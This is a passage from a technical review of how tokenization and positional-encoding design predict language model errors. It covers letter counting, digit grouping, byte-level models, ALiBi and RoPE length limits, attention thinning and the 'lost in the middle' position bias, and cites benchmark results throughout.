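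All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The scores are useful for comparing tasks and properties, but they are not evidence that current frontier models cannot count letters.

### Counting the length of a string

Larni and colleagues reported in October 2026 that accuracy on the "count_chars" task falls sharply as English words take up more tokens, which seems to contradict CharBench. With no reasoning and no examples in the prompt, models were right on 97.7% of one-token words and 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%.

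But in CharBench the model counts how often one letter occurs, while in "count_chars" it counts every character in the string. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model can ignore any token without an "r", but to get the length right it needs every token's length.

The bins also confound token count with word length. One-token words in this test include "getter" and "terminal", while six-token words are long and usually rare. Accuracy could therefore fall because the words are longer or less familiar, even if the number of tokens had no effect.

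Another part of SyntaxBench separates these explanations better. For each English word, Larni and colleagues generated a random string of letters of the same length. Random letters rarely form familiar pieces, so tokenizers split them into shorter tokens, with 1.9 characters per token on average, compared with 3.2 for the English words.

Models rarely did significantly worse on the random strings, although they should have if extra tokens made strings harder to measure. Across eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and six tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. On string length, with four examples in the prompt and no reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0% on English words and 97.0% on random strings. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English words, with 75.5% against 64.0% on random strings.

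So among strings of equal length, accuracy is often higher for those with more tokens, the opposite of what the bins suggest. Larni and colleagues also note that random strings did better than English words in every bin that contained both. But length could explain that too, because six tokens cover about 17 letters of English on average and only about 11 letters of a random string.

They conclude that tokenization, not familiarity, explains why random strings were easier. This is plausible, since the model has to learn the length of each long token, while short tokens are easy to learn. CharBench's result about letters inside long tokens also supports this explanation. But familiarity probably matters as well. "Terminal" has eight letters in one token, which should make its length hard to determine, yet models made only one error in 44 on the group that includes it. A model has many chances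 to learn the length of a common word. To separate the two influences, an experiment would have to hold word length and frequency constant and change only how the word is split into tokens.

### Extracting text by character offset

In the hardest SyntaxBench task, the model must return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, was right 6.75% of the time with four examples in the prompt, and most of the others scored 0.5% or less.

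The position formula makes this failure fairly predictable. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, or about 490 tokens at a typical rate for English. To find a place halfway through, the model has to add up the lengths of about 245 tokens. If it knew each length with 99% reliability and its errors were independent, it would get all of them right only about 9% of the time:

0.99²⁴⁵ ≈ 0.085

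A model could number the characters one by one in its reasoning, but Larni and colleagues limited replies to 8,192 tokens, which leaves little room for that in the longer documents. About a fifth of gpt-oss-20b's replies had no readable answer, so its score partly reflects unfinished replies. Larni and colleagues advise developers to use ordinary code for this task because a single line gives the exact answer.

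### Changing the split without changing the text

These correlations leave open whether the split causes the errors. Boman proposes a direct test, which is to change one stage of the system, keep the rest, and compare the error rates:

Δ = (error rate with the normal split) − (error rate with the changed split)

A positive Δ shows that the change helped. It doesn't prove that the split is the only cause, because the stages interact.

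As with glitch token repairs, someone who runs the model directly can split the same text differently, such as into one token per letter. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models on 20 benchmarks, and the models performed surprisingly well on splits that were absent from their training. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with one token per character. The figures were 87.7% and 79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 73.1% and 62.0% for OLMo-2-7B. This held only for models trained to follow instructions, as the base models mostly produced misspelled nonsense.

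In a letter-counting test, Llama-3.1-8B received words that normally form a single token of 5 to 10 characters, the case in which the tokenizer should do the most harm. Splitting the words into letters raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, so Δ is 7 percentage points. Normal tokenization therefore causes some errors, but about four-fifths of the errors remained when every letter had its own token.

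Splitting text into single characters lowered the same model's score on CUTE, a broader benchmark of spelling and word editing. Its questions resemble "Replace every 'e' with 'a' in 'there'", an example from *StochasTok* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% with normal tokens and 52.7% with characters. Some CUTE questions concern whole words, where single letters don't help, and the unfamiliar split makes the instructions harder for the model to process.

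*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models cope with separate letters. Yang and colleagues gave three models text as single characters and compared each model's internal vectors with its embeddings. In the best layer, 51% to 97% of the original tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark, appeared among the five closest matches at some position. Removing the directions for these tokens from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, but removing them from late layers had little effect. The models apparently put the words back together and then work with those. This may be why separate letters help less with counting than one might expect, though Yang and colleagues tested question answering, not spelling.

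Conversely, different tokens in a model's output can produce the same text. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and asked open models to replace them with other words. In over 11,000 trials, the models sometimes returned the same word in different tokens, for example "un", "bel" and "ievable" in place of the single token for "unbelievable". The paper calls these "phantom edits", sorts them into eight types, and argues that the model treats the word as changed.

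That goes beyond their evidence. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of these cases replaced one single token with another, mainly the same word with or without a space in front. The brackets may have caused many of them, because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it. If the model copies the word instead of replacing it and drops the bracket, it will often use the other token, whether or not it "believed" anything.

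Blocking the tokens involved reduced phantom edits to about 0–5% of trials. A large drop was almost guaranteed, since the blocked tokens were the ones being counted. Most models also left fewer words unchanged, which is more informative because it suggests that some had a suitable replacement available. A tokenizer file can show which words exist in several versions, but these experiments do not show that this predicts errors in other tasks.

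### Where the digits fall

The split has a much larger effect on long sums. Ayoobi and colleagues, citing Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024), say that splitting numbers from left to right hides the place value of the digits. Llama-3.1's tokenizer does this three digits at a time, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0", while a person would group the digits as 1,000,000.

One of Zheng and colleagues' test sums was 8492079913 + 4877278482. The two ways of grouping the digits are:

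| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 849 207 991 3 | 487 727 848 2 |
| From the right | 8 492 079 913 | 4 877 278 482 |

In the first row, the value of "849" depends on how many digits follow it. Here it means 849 × 10⁷, but in a nine-digit number the same token would mean 849 × 10⁶. In the second row, the last group always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on, so a model can add matching groups and carry:

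913 + 482 = 1395, so write 395 and carry 1

079 + 278 + 1 = 358

492 + 877 = 1369, so write 369 and carry 1

8 + 4 + 1 = 13

The answer is 13,369,358,395. Grouping digits from the right raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% across 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, with no further training. The change removed more than half of the errors, compared with about a fifth in the letter-counting test.

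This is the strongest case for a forecast from tokenizer files, because anyone can find the digit rule in a few minutes, and the weights and sums were the same in both runs. But the rule varies between models, and Zheng and colleagues reported this result for only one model. The remaining 29.8% of errors must have other causes. The forecast also matters less for a system that can use a calculator.

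### Models that read bytes

Another way to test whether the tokenizer causes spelling errors is to remove it. A byte-level model receives text one byte at a time, and an unaccented English letter is one byte. If the tokenizer is the cause, such a model should make fewer spelling errors. The table gives CUTE scores from three papers. The versions of the test differ, so only scores within a row are comparable.

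| Comparison | With a tokenizer | With bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Models with 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 80.8% | 99.9% |
| Original Olmo 3 and its byte version, Bolmo | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| Olmo 3 after the same extra training, and Bolmo | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B and its byte version, without reasoning | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B and its byte version, with reasoning | 89.4% | 91.2% |

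The first row comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained both kinds of model at five sizes on the same amount of text. The tokenizer isn't the only difference between them, because the byte models take about four times as many steps to read that text and had a different training recipe. Both kinds were also trained on CUTE-style tasks.

A comparison within the tokenizer models avoids these problems. When Wang and colleagues asked these models to spell out random strings, the models were right at least 99% of the time at every size. On English words, accuracy was only 51.7% for the smallest model and 81.8% for the largest. The byte models scored close to 100% on both. The tokenizer models had therefore learned how to spell out a string but not the spellings of many English tokens, though larger models had learned more of them. This is also good evidence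 for Larni and colleagues' interpretation of their random strings.

Training data also affects spelling errors. *Bolmo* (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model, into a byte model, using extra training data that included about 0.04% exercises in spelling and editing words. The byte model scored 21.7 points higher on CUTE than the original. Olmo 3 gained 16 points from the same extra training with its tokenizer unchanged, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not require a new tokenizer. A forecast of spelling errors can therefore go out of date when a developer adds a few such exercises, even if the tokenizer stays the same.

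Reading bytes does not guarantee good results either. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compares a byte model called AU-Net with a BPE model. AU-Net was better at spelling words (97.3% against 91.5%), but slightly worse at inserting letters (7.8% against 9.6%) and at telling whether a word contains a letter (59.8% against 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%). In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), the plain byte model did clearly better than the tokenizer model on CUTE, but there was no clear winner on general benchmarks.

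The Qwen rows are the most relevant to current models. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (November 2026) cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, kept the other weights, and trained the model further on bytes. Without reasoning, its accuracy at replacing letters rose from 37.2% to 71.2% and at inserting them from 21.2% to 44.2%. Its accuracy on whole-word tasks hardly changed, as expected if the letter errors arose because the tokenizer hid spelling. However, the original model did not get the same extra training, so some of the gain may come from that.

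Counting improved less. Without reasoning, the original model scored 6% to 23% on four Chinese tasks that involve counting, finding positions and reversing text, and the byte model scored 25% to 37%. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the byte model still had to group bytes before it could count characters. But the low scores also fit the theory that counting in a single pass is hard for these models, whatever units they receive.

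The conversion also slowed the model, and it lost some of its knowledge about characters. The byte model produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed, and its accuracy at identifying characters with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. Its scores on two mathematics benchmarks barely changed when it answered without reasoning. Qwen3.8's original tokenizer already passes digits to the model one at a time, so there was no digit grouping to fix.

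### Reasoning and code

Reasoning closes most of the gap between the two versions of Qwen3.8. It raised the CUTE score of the original model, which has the tokenizer, from 75.2% to 89.4%, presumably because the model could write a word out letter by letter before editing it. Reasoning can take a lot of text, however. On CUTE's word-deletion task, the original model averaged 3,306 tokens per question and reached the output limit on 36 of 100 questions.

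Reasoning does not always help. Larni and colleagues found that, with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. With no examples, reasoning raised the figure from 91.9% to 95.5%. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made almost no difference on the easier tasks, but the average number of reasoning tokens logged for this model was zero. Either the model did not reason or the software failed to record it, so this result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

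With reasoning and four examples, Qwen3.6-27B gave the correct length for all 400 strings. The forecast that "models cannot count characters" is therefore already wrong for a mid-sized open model on words of ordinary length. Counting long runs of identical items is a separate problem. Dai and Fan (2026) found in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that reasoning did not raise the typical limit on this task.

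A system that can run code has an even easier route, because standard functions count letters, measure strings and add large numbers exactly. It can still fail if it does not run code or copies the string into the code incorrectly. An evaluator should check for those errors first, because how the tokenizer splits a word affects the result only if the model does the counting itself.

### A procedure for forecasting from the tokenizer

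1. Tokenize the exact text that the model will receive, including any space or quotation mark before the word, since these can change the split. Set aside strings that contain glitch tokens, because they can fail for other reasons.
2. Compute the property in the table below that fits the task.
3. Build pairs of questions that differ in this property but match in word length, word frequency and how common the correct answer is. For letter counting, match the number of times the letter occurs as well.
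4. If the model's weights are available, give it the same text with a different split. If the errors persist, the split is probably not their main cause, though an unfamiliar split can also create new errors. For a closed model, putting spaces between the letters is a rough substitute, but it changes the text as well as the tokens.
5. State whether the forecast applies with or without reasoning and code, and test that setting.

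| Task | What to compute | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter | Occurrences of the letter and length of the word; the number of tokens adds almost nothing | Low for any forecast from the tokenizer alone |
| Finding a letter's position | Length of the token that holds the letter | Moderate for answers without working; the correlation is real but small |
| Measuring a string | Characters per token, among strings of equal length | Moderate; common words can be easy even as one long token |
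| Spelling or editing a word | Whether the word consists of long tokens | Good for small models without reasoning; a little spelling practice in training can remove much of the problem |
| Extracting text by character offset | Number of tokens before the offset | Good for mid-sized open models without code |
| Adding long numbers | Whether digits form groups from the left, form groups from the right or stay single | Good evidence from one model that left-hand groups do harm; test each new model |
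| Replacing words | Words that exist with and without a leading space | Low; the brackets in the main experiment may explain many of the cases |

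## Predicting how far back a model can read

The tokenizer determines which units a model receives, and the configuration file can be used to predict how far back in a text the model can still use them. The simplest case is ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), a positional encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. With ALiBi, one can compute the distance beyond which an attention head gives a token a weight of exactly zero. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) derives this distance, checks it in existing models, and tests whether it matters.

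### The blindness distance of an ALiBi head

With ALiBi, the score between position *i* and an earlier position *j* becomes

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d − m · (i − j)

where *m* is the head's slope. Engineers fix the slopes before training and give each head in a layer a different one, so that some heads concentrate on nearby tokens and others reach further.

When softmax takes the exponential of a very negative score, the computer rounds the result to zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use for training, this happens at about −92.19. If we leave aside the content part of the score, a head loses a token completely once *m* times the distance reaches 92.19:

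blindness distance = 92.19 / m, rounded up

The smallest version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, has 16 heads per layer, with slopes from 2^−0.5 (about 0.707) down to 2^−8 (1/256). The head with the steepest slope stops attending to tokens at a distance of 131, and the head with the flattest slope at 23,601.

Schröder and colleagues list limits of 124 and 22,358 tokens for these heads (87.34 / 0.707 ≈ 124 and 87.34 × 256 ≈ 22,358). They used a threshold of −87.34, where bfloat16 numbers become subnormal, meaning they are still above zero but have fewer digits. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential reaches zero only at −103.28, which moves the limits to 147 and 26,440 tokens. Such a forecast therefore has to specify the number format and the threshold.

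Adding one point to the content part of the score also shifts the limit, by 1.4 tokens in the steepest head and 256 tokens in the flattest. The forecast is therefore precise for steep heads and rather imprecise for flat ones.

BLOOM's training texts were 2,048 tokens long. By the −92.19 threshold, half of its heads can no longer attend to part of the text before they reach the end of a text that long. At the last position, 35.6% of the attention weights, averaged over heads, should be zero.

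### A correct prediction with no measurable cost

Schröder and colleagues measured the share of zero weights in BLOOM and two other ALiBi models, Falcon-RW and MPT, and found that the share closely followed the predicted curve. All three models got much worse at predicting text once its length reached about 1.5 times their training length. But this decline did not track the share of zeros, and models often fail beyond their training length for other reasons.

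To distinguish between the explanations, they trained models with 148 million parameters, with five runs per design. One design clamps the distance penalty at −87, so it can never push a weight to zero. If blindness harmed retrieval, clamping should have improved it.

They tested retrieval in several ways. In the passkey test, the model has to repeat a phrase from the start of the prompt after a stretch of filler text. In the needle test, it has to find a code inside a real document. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, first for distances within the training length and then for longer distances, up to 4,096 tokens. An area of 1 means the model was always right.

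| Design | Passkey, within / beyond | Needle, within / beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ALiBi | 0.80 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.13 |
| Clamped penalty | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.13 |
| Flat slopes, almost no blindness | 0.98 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.01 |
| Logarithm of distance | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.63 / 0.06 |
| Logarithm and new slopes | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.67 |
| Logarithm, new slopes and capped content scores | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.58 |

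Clamping changed almost nothing, either here or on standard benchmarks. This is because a penalty of −87 multiplies a token's weight by about 10⁻³⁸, which is practically the same as zero in an average. In BLOOM's steepest head, the factor already falls below one millionth after 20 tokens, so a token stops mattering to that head long before the blindness distance, where its weight becomes zero.

Taking the logarithm of the distance slows the decay, because the factor becomes (distance + 1)^−m. At 124 tokens, the factor for BLOOM's steepest slope would be about 0.03 instead of 10⁻³⁸. Schröder and colleagues also chose new slopes for their best designs, so that each head's factor falls to about one ten-thousandth at a set distance between 32 and 8,192 tokens. These changes and a cap on content scores raised passkey retrieval beyond the training length from 0.05 to 0.98. Clamping had also removed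 the zeros but without a similar gain, so the gain probably came from the slower decay.

The forecast was right about the mechanism, but the failure that the mechanism suggested did not occur. Whether a mechanism exists and whether it reduces accuracy are separate predictions that need separate tests. The design with flat slopes, for example, nearly eliminated blindness but was worse than ordinary ALiBi at finding needles. When Schröder and colleagues switched off the steepest head in every layer of the ordinary model, all its retrieval scores fell to zero, even though those heads cannot reach past about 130 tokens. Other heads apparently depend on the output of these steep heads.

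These were small models, and blindness might matter more in large ones. A weight of exactly zero passes no training signal back, so a steep head may never learn to use distant text. Schröder and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Rotation angles that training never covered

Few developers still use ALiBi. RoPE, the encoding in gpt-oss and most other open models, does not force attention weights to zero at any distance, but its configuration still lets us predict how a model will handle text longer than its training length.

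RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle that grows with position. Pair *n* turns by ω_n radians per token:

ω_n = B^(−n/h), for n = 0, 1, …, h − 1

*B* is the base, a number in the configuration file, and *h* is the number of pairs. In the score between a query and a key, only the difference between their rotations remains. The score at distance *t* is therefore a sum of waves:

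score(t) = Σ_n r_n · cos(t · ω_n + φ_n)

The strengths *r_n* and offsets *φ_n* depend on the two tokens' content. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example using Llama 3's base of 500,000 and 64 pairs. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

Models use the fast and slow pairs differently. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 7B and found that a few heads use the fast pairs to attend to an exact position, such as the previous token. Most heads put far more strength into the slow pairs, which seem to carry meaning because they hardly change from one token to the next.

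During training, a pair goes through every possible angle only if a full turn fits into the training length *L* (L · ω_n ≥ 2π). With Llama 3's base and training texts of 8,192 tokens, 35 of the 64 pairs do. The other 29 reach new angles as soon as a text exceeds the training length. These are the slow pairs, which Gemma relies on most, so the forecast is that performance will fail seriously soon after that length.

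Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on much longer ones, using tasks from RULER, a set of long-context tests. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for finding one needle, finding the right needle among several, and following a value through a chain of variables.

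| Encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 / 99 / 42 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 100 / 99 / 42 | 99 / 93 / 21 | 92 / 84 / 6 | 44 / 39 / 1 |
| HoPE | 100 / 99 / 54 | 99 / 92 / 16 | 75 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The RoPE model failed completely at 16K. YaRN, the method OpenAI used to extend gpt-oss, slows the rotation so that longer texts stay within familiar angles. It restored most of the needle scores when applied to the same weights with no further training. YaRN also sharpens attention, so the angles may not account for all of the recovery. HoPE provides independent evidence because it leaves the slow pairs unrotated, so they never reach unfamiliar angles. The model that Hu and colleagues trained with HoPE still found single needles 99% of the time at 16K. Unseen angles are therefore a good explanation for the sudden collapse, but they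 cannot explain why the HoPE model also failed by 128K.

A larger model collapsed in the same way. In *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter RoPE model at 8K and then briefly at 32K. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 13 at 32K and 2,280 at 64K.

The longest text used in training is a better guide to how far back a model can read than its RoPE base, although developers do not always publish that length. The base is the RoPE setting that is easiest to find in a configuration file, and it can be too small for a given context length. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each length and reports that a model with too small a base can keep a low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve information. But neither a large base nor YaRN guarantees long reach. When Wang, Shen and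 colleagues raised the base from 500,000 to 200 million for the 32K stage, perplexity at 64K stayed at about 2,280. YaRN lowered the 64K perplexity only to 1,963 in the 7-billion-parameter model. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka et al. (2026) report that a larger base helps within the training length and hurts beyond it.

A model with no positional encoding can still fail beyond the lengths it trained on, even though it has no angles to go wrong. Hu and colleagues trained one with a sparse form of attention. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score at 8K rose from 82.3% to 88.7%, while its score at 128K fell from 42.0% to 1.0%. The model had apparently learned position from other cues, in a way that worked only at its training lengths. The configuration was the same at both stages, so nobody could have used it to predict the difference.

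### Rounding errors and unstable preferences

RoPE has a numerical weakness too. In exact arithmetic, only the distance between two tokens affects the rotation, so adding 16 to every position number should change nothing. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried such shifts on LLaMA-2-7B with texts of 4,096 tokens. Attention stayed the same in 32-bit arithmetic but changed in bfloat16. Most of the change involved the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew with the length of the text.

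Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether this rounding error reduces accuracy. They trained models on long sequences made of many documents, in which tokens could attend only within their own document. Position numbers can run on through the whole sequence or restart at each document, and in exact arithmetic both choices give the same result. Restarting gave consistently better RULER scores. So this rounding error, unlike ALiBi's, seems to reduce accuracy, though they say that their explanation needs further testing.

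Some theorists argue that RoPE would fail on long texts even with perfect arithmetic and familiar angles. Suppose the query "country" gives the key "France" a higher score than "chair" when both are close. The fast waves in the score behave almost like random noise as distance changes, so "chair" may score higher at some distances. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. They call the opposite weakness positional insensitivity, where moving a key by one token changes the score too little to tell the two positions apart. Stronger fast pairs make positions easier to distinguish but increase the noise. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys has at least one of these problems beyond some length.

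Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that the chance of such a reversal and the chance of favoring a much more distant position over a nearer one both approach 50% as the context grows. According to their analysis, raising RoPE's base helps a model tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart, and using many heads and layers does not solve the problem.

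These results describe what happens as length increases without limit, and trained models can delay it. Gemma, for example, uses slow pairs more than fast ones, which keeps noise low. Practical evidence for the theory is mixed. Wu and colleagues strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining. Accuracy rose in about two-thirds of 49 task settings, by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. But they tried several strengths for each task and reported the best one on the same examples, so some of these gains are probably due to chance.

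Their diagnosis may be more useful for forecasting than the repair. It estimates both weaknesses from queries and keys recorded while the model runs. Reasoning tasks were more prone to reversal, and tasks with several needles were more prone to insensitivity. The tasks ranked fairly similarly across the two models (a correlation of 0.66).

Researchers also disagree about whether RoPE favors nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues show that if queries and keys are random and independent, the expected attention score is zero at every distance, and that a head can learn to attend most strongly at any distance. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that RoPE favors nearby tokens on average if queries and keys tend to be aligned, and they found such alignment in a trained model. These results are compatible because a model can favor nearby tokens on average even if particular heads don't. With a base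 of 500,000, the theorem only compares tokens two or three positions back with tokens more than 500,000 positions back, and doesn't cover the distances in between.

### Attention thins out as the text grows

The HoPE model's decline at 32K probably has more to do with the thinning of softmax attention over long texts. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must eventually affect every head that attends to the whole text. Their argument starts from the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary can produce only a limited range of scores. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, one token gets the most weight when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest:

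largest possible weight = e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

For a fixed δ this shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens *n* grows. How soon it matters depends on δ, which the configuration file does not contain. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 7B on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was 5.82, and e^5.82 is about 337, so even in this best case:

n = 4,000: 337 / 4,336 ≈ 7.8%

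n = 128,000: 337 / 128,336 ≈ 0.26%

n = 1,000,000: 337 / 1,000,336 ≈ 0.03%

An average head therefore cannot single out one token in a long text. But the largest δ in the same model was 32.74, and in the best case a head with that range could keep half its weight on one token among more than 100 trillion. The theorem still applies to that head, but the limit matters only at lengths nobody uses. Real heads do worse than these figures because some competing tokens score close to the top. Still, the calculation suggests a forecaster should look for the sharpest heads, since a model needs only a few good ones to retrieve a fact.

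Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed this thinning directly. They built a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a collection of documents and outputs the ID of the one that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, about a million tokens. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, it chose the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents and 0.2% of the time among 10,000. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still scored that document highest more often than the model chose it, so the model failed partly because the many other documents together outweighed the one those heads had found.

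A standard remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If a token leads all others by Δ and the factor is s · ln n, then

weight = n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

The weight now approaches 1 when sΔ is greater than 1, however long the text. Gollapudi and colleagues combined this scaling with a step that limits attention to selected documents, and accuracy among 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. Adding an extra term to the softmax denominator barely helped, which makes sense because such a term can only lower the share of every token, including the right one. The learned term in gpt-oss therefore probably doesn't protect against thinning.

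Researchers have proposed growth rates for this factor ranging from (ln n)^(1/2) to (ln n)^2. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the top. If the factor grows too slowly, the head cannot separate these tokens, and if it grows too fast, attention collapses onto very few tokens. Finding such scaling in a configuration file therefore does not establish that it is strong enough.

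Most of the fall from 95.8% came from the task getting harder rather than from thinning. Gollapudi and colleagues used the same data to train a conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately and so has no attention to dilute. Its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Only the last 20 points of the decline were therefore specific to reading everything at once. Tests that add distractors as they add length can make these two effects hard to separate.

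### Layers that read only part of the text

The local layers in gpt-oss, whose heads cover only 128 tokens, are an example of sliding-window attention, which saves computation. Information can still travel further by moving one window back in each layer:

greatest reach ≈ window × number of layers

On their own, the 18 local layers of gpt-oss-120b could carry information back about 2,300 tokens, less than 2% of the context window. Anything from further back has to pass through one of the 18 full-attention layers. If a model had only sliding-window layers, a token beyond the limit given by the formula could not affect the next word in a single pass, whatever its weights.

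Actual reach can be much shorter, because each layer has to preserve what the previous one passed on. Schröder and colleagues trained an ALiBi model in which no head can attend beyond about 512 tokens, though its 30 layers could in theory relay information more than 15,000 tokens. On passkeys within 2,048 tokens it scored 0.85, slightly above ordinary ALiBi, so relaying works for a phrase that stands out from repetitive filler. On needles in real documents it scored 0.45, against 0.65 for ordinary ALiBi. Depth also helped with passkeys. Ordinary ALiBi models of about the same size scored 0.58 with 15 layers and 0.91 with 45, but needle scores showed no such clear trend.

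Sparse attention selects which blocks of text each query reads, however far away they are. This limits thinning, since a fixed number of blocks contains a fixed number of competing tokens. But if the wrong blocks are selected, the tokens the model needs get no weight at all. Hu and colleagues compared full attention with three sparse designs, all with HoPE. The second column shows how much the entropy of attention, a measure of how widely it spreads, changed between 8K and 64K. The others show accuracy at finding the right needle among several.

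| Attention | Change in entropy | 8K | 32K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.64 | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| DashAttention (variable number of blocks) | 1.38 | 45% | 1% | 0% |
| NSA (fixed number of blocks) | 0.31 | 58% | 10% | 0% |
| HiLS (fixed number of blocks) | 0.20 | 91% | 89% | 91% |

The two designs with a fixed number of blocks kept their attention almost equally concentrated, as expected, but of the two, only NSA failed on long texts. Beyond 8K, it ranked the block with the needle first much less often, while the rate for HiLS hardly changed. A configuration file that lists sparse attention is therefore grounds for predicting that attention will thin less, but not that retrieval will be good, because retrieval depends on how well the model selects blocks. All three sparse designs were also less accurate than full attention at 8K, the length they had trained on.

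*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) separates the compute and memory demands of long contexts from the thinning of attention. The compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the context length, and at a million tokens the stored keys and values take up more memory than the weights of most models. Linear attention avoids these compute and memory demands by keeping a running summary of fixed size.

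The summary's fixed size also limits what the model can recall exactly. If each key in a head has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be linearly independent, so a simple summary can keep no more than 128 arbitrary keys fully separate. Beyond that number, looking up one key also retrieves parts of what was stored under others. The model can still remember the gist of a long text, or learn to store only what matters. Recall errors are likely when a prompt contains hundreds of similar entries and the question could concern any of them. Full-attention layers in the same model can compensate, which is one reason developers mix the two kinds of layer.

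### Position bias before and after training

A fact's position in the prompt can matter as well as how far back it is. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude answered questions well when the relevant document came first or last among many, and worse when it was in between. This effect became known as "lost in the middle". It has an older cause in the models' design, though many researchers blamed training or RoPE.

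Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyzes a model with random weights. Before training, all attention scores are close to zero, so each position simply averages everything up to itself. With *H* layers of such averaging, the influence on the final position of a token a fraction *x* of the way through the text is

influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so there is no bias. With two layers it is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way in, 0.69 halfway in, and 0.11 at 90%. Early tokens gain because more positions can attend to them and pass their content on. The end of the text has a separate advantage. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the last token's own vector has a direct route to the output.

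Chowdhury found the predicted U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, both with and without RoPE, and the trained version still had it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already traced the advantage of early tokens to the causal mask. It also derives similar results for sliding windows and finds that encodings such as RoPE partly counteract the effect. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also includes the direct route, and its predictions came close to the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets.

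Chowdhury, however, measured how strongly a small change at each position affects the final vector, and does not claim that this influence determines whether a model finds a fact. The direct route in the theory also helps only the very last token, while Liu and colleagues saw good results for whole documents near the end, so training must contribute to that side of the curve. An evaluator can predict from the design that a model will tend to use the middle less, but not how many answers it will get wrong, or whether it will get any wrong. Testing this takes little effort, since the evaluator only has to move the same fact to different places in the same prompt.

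### Usable and advertised length

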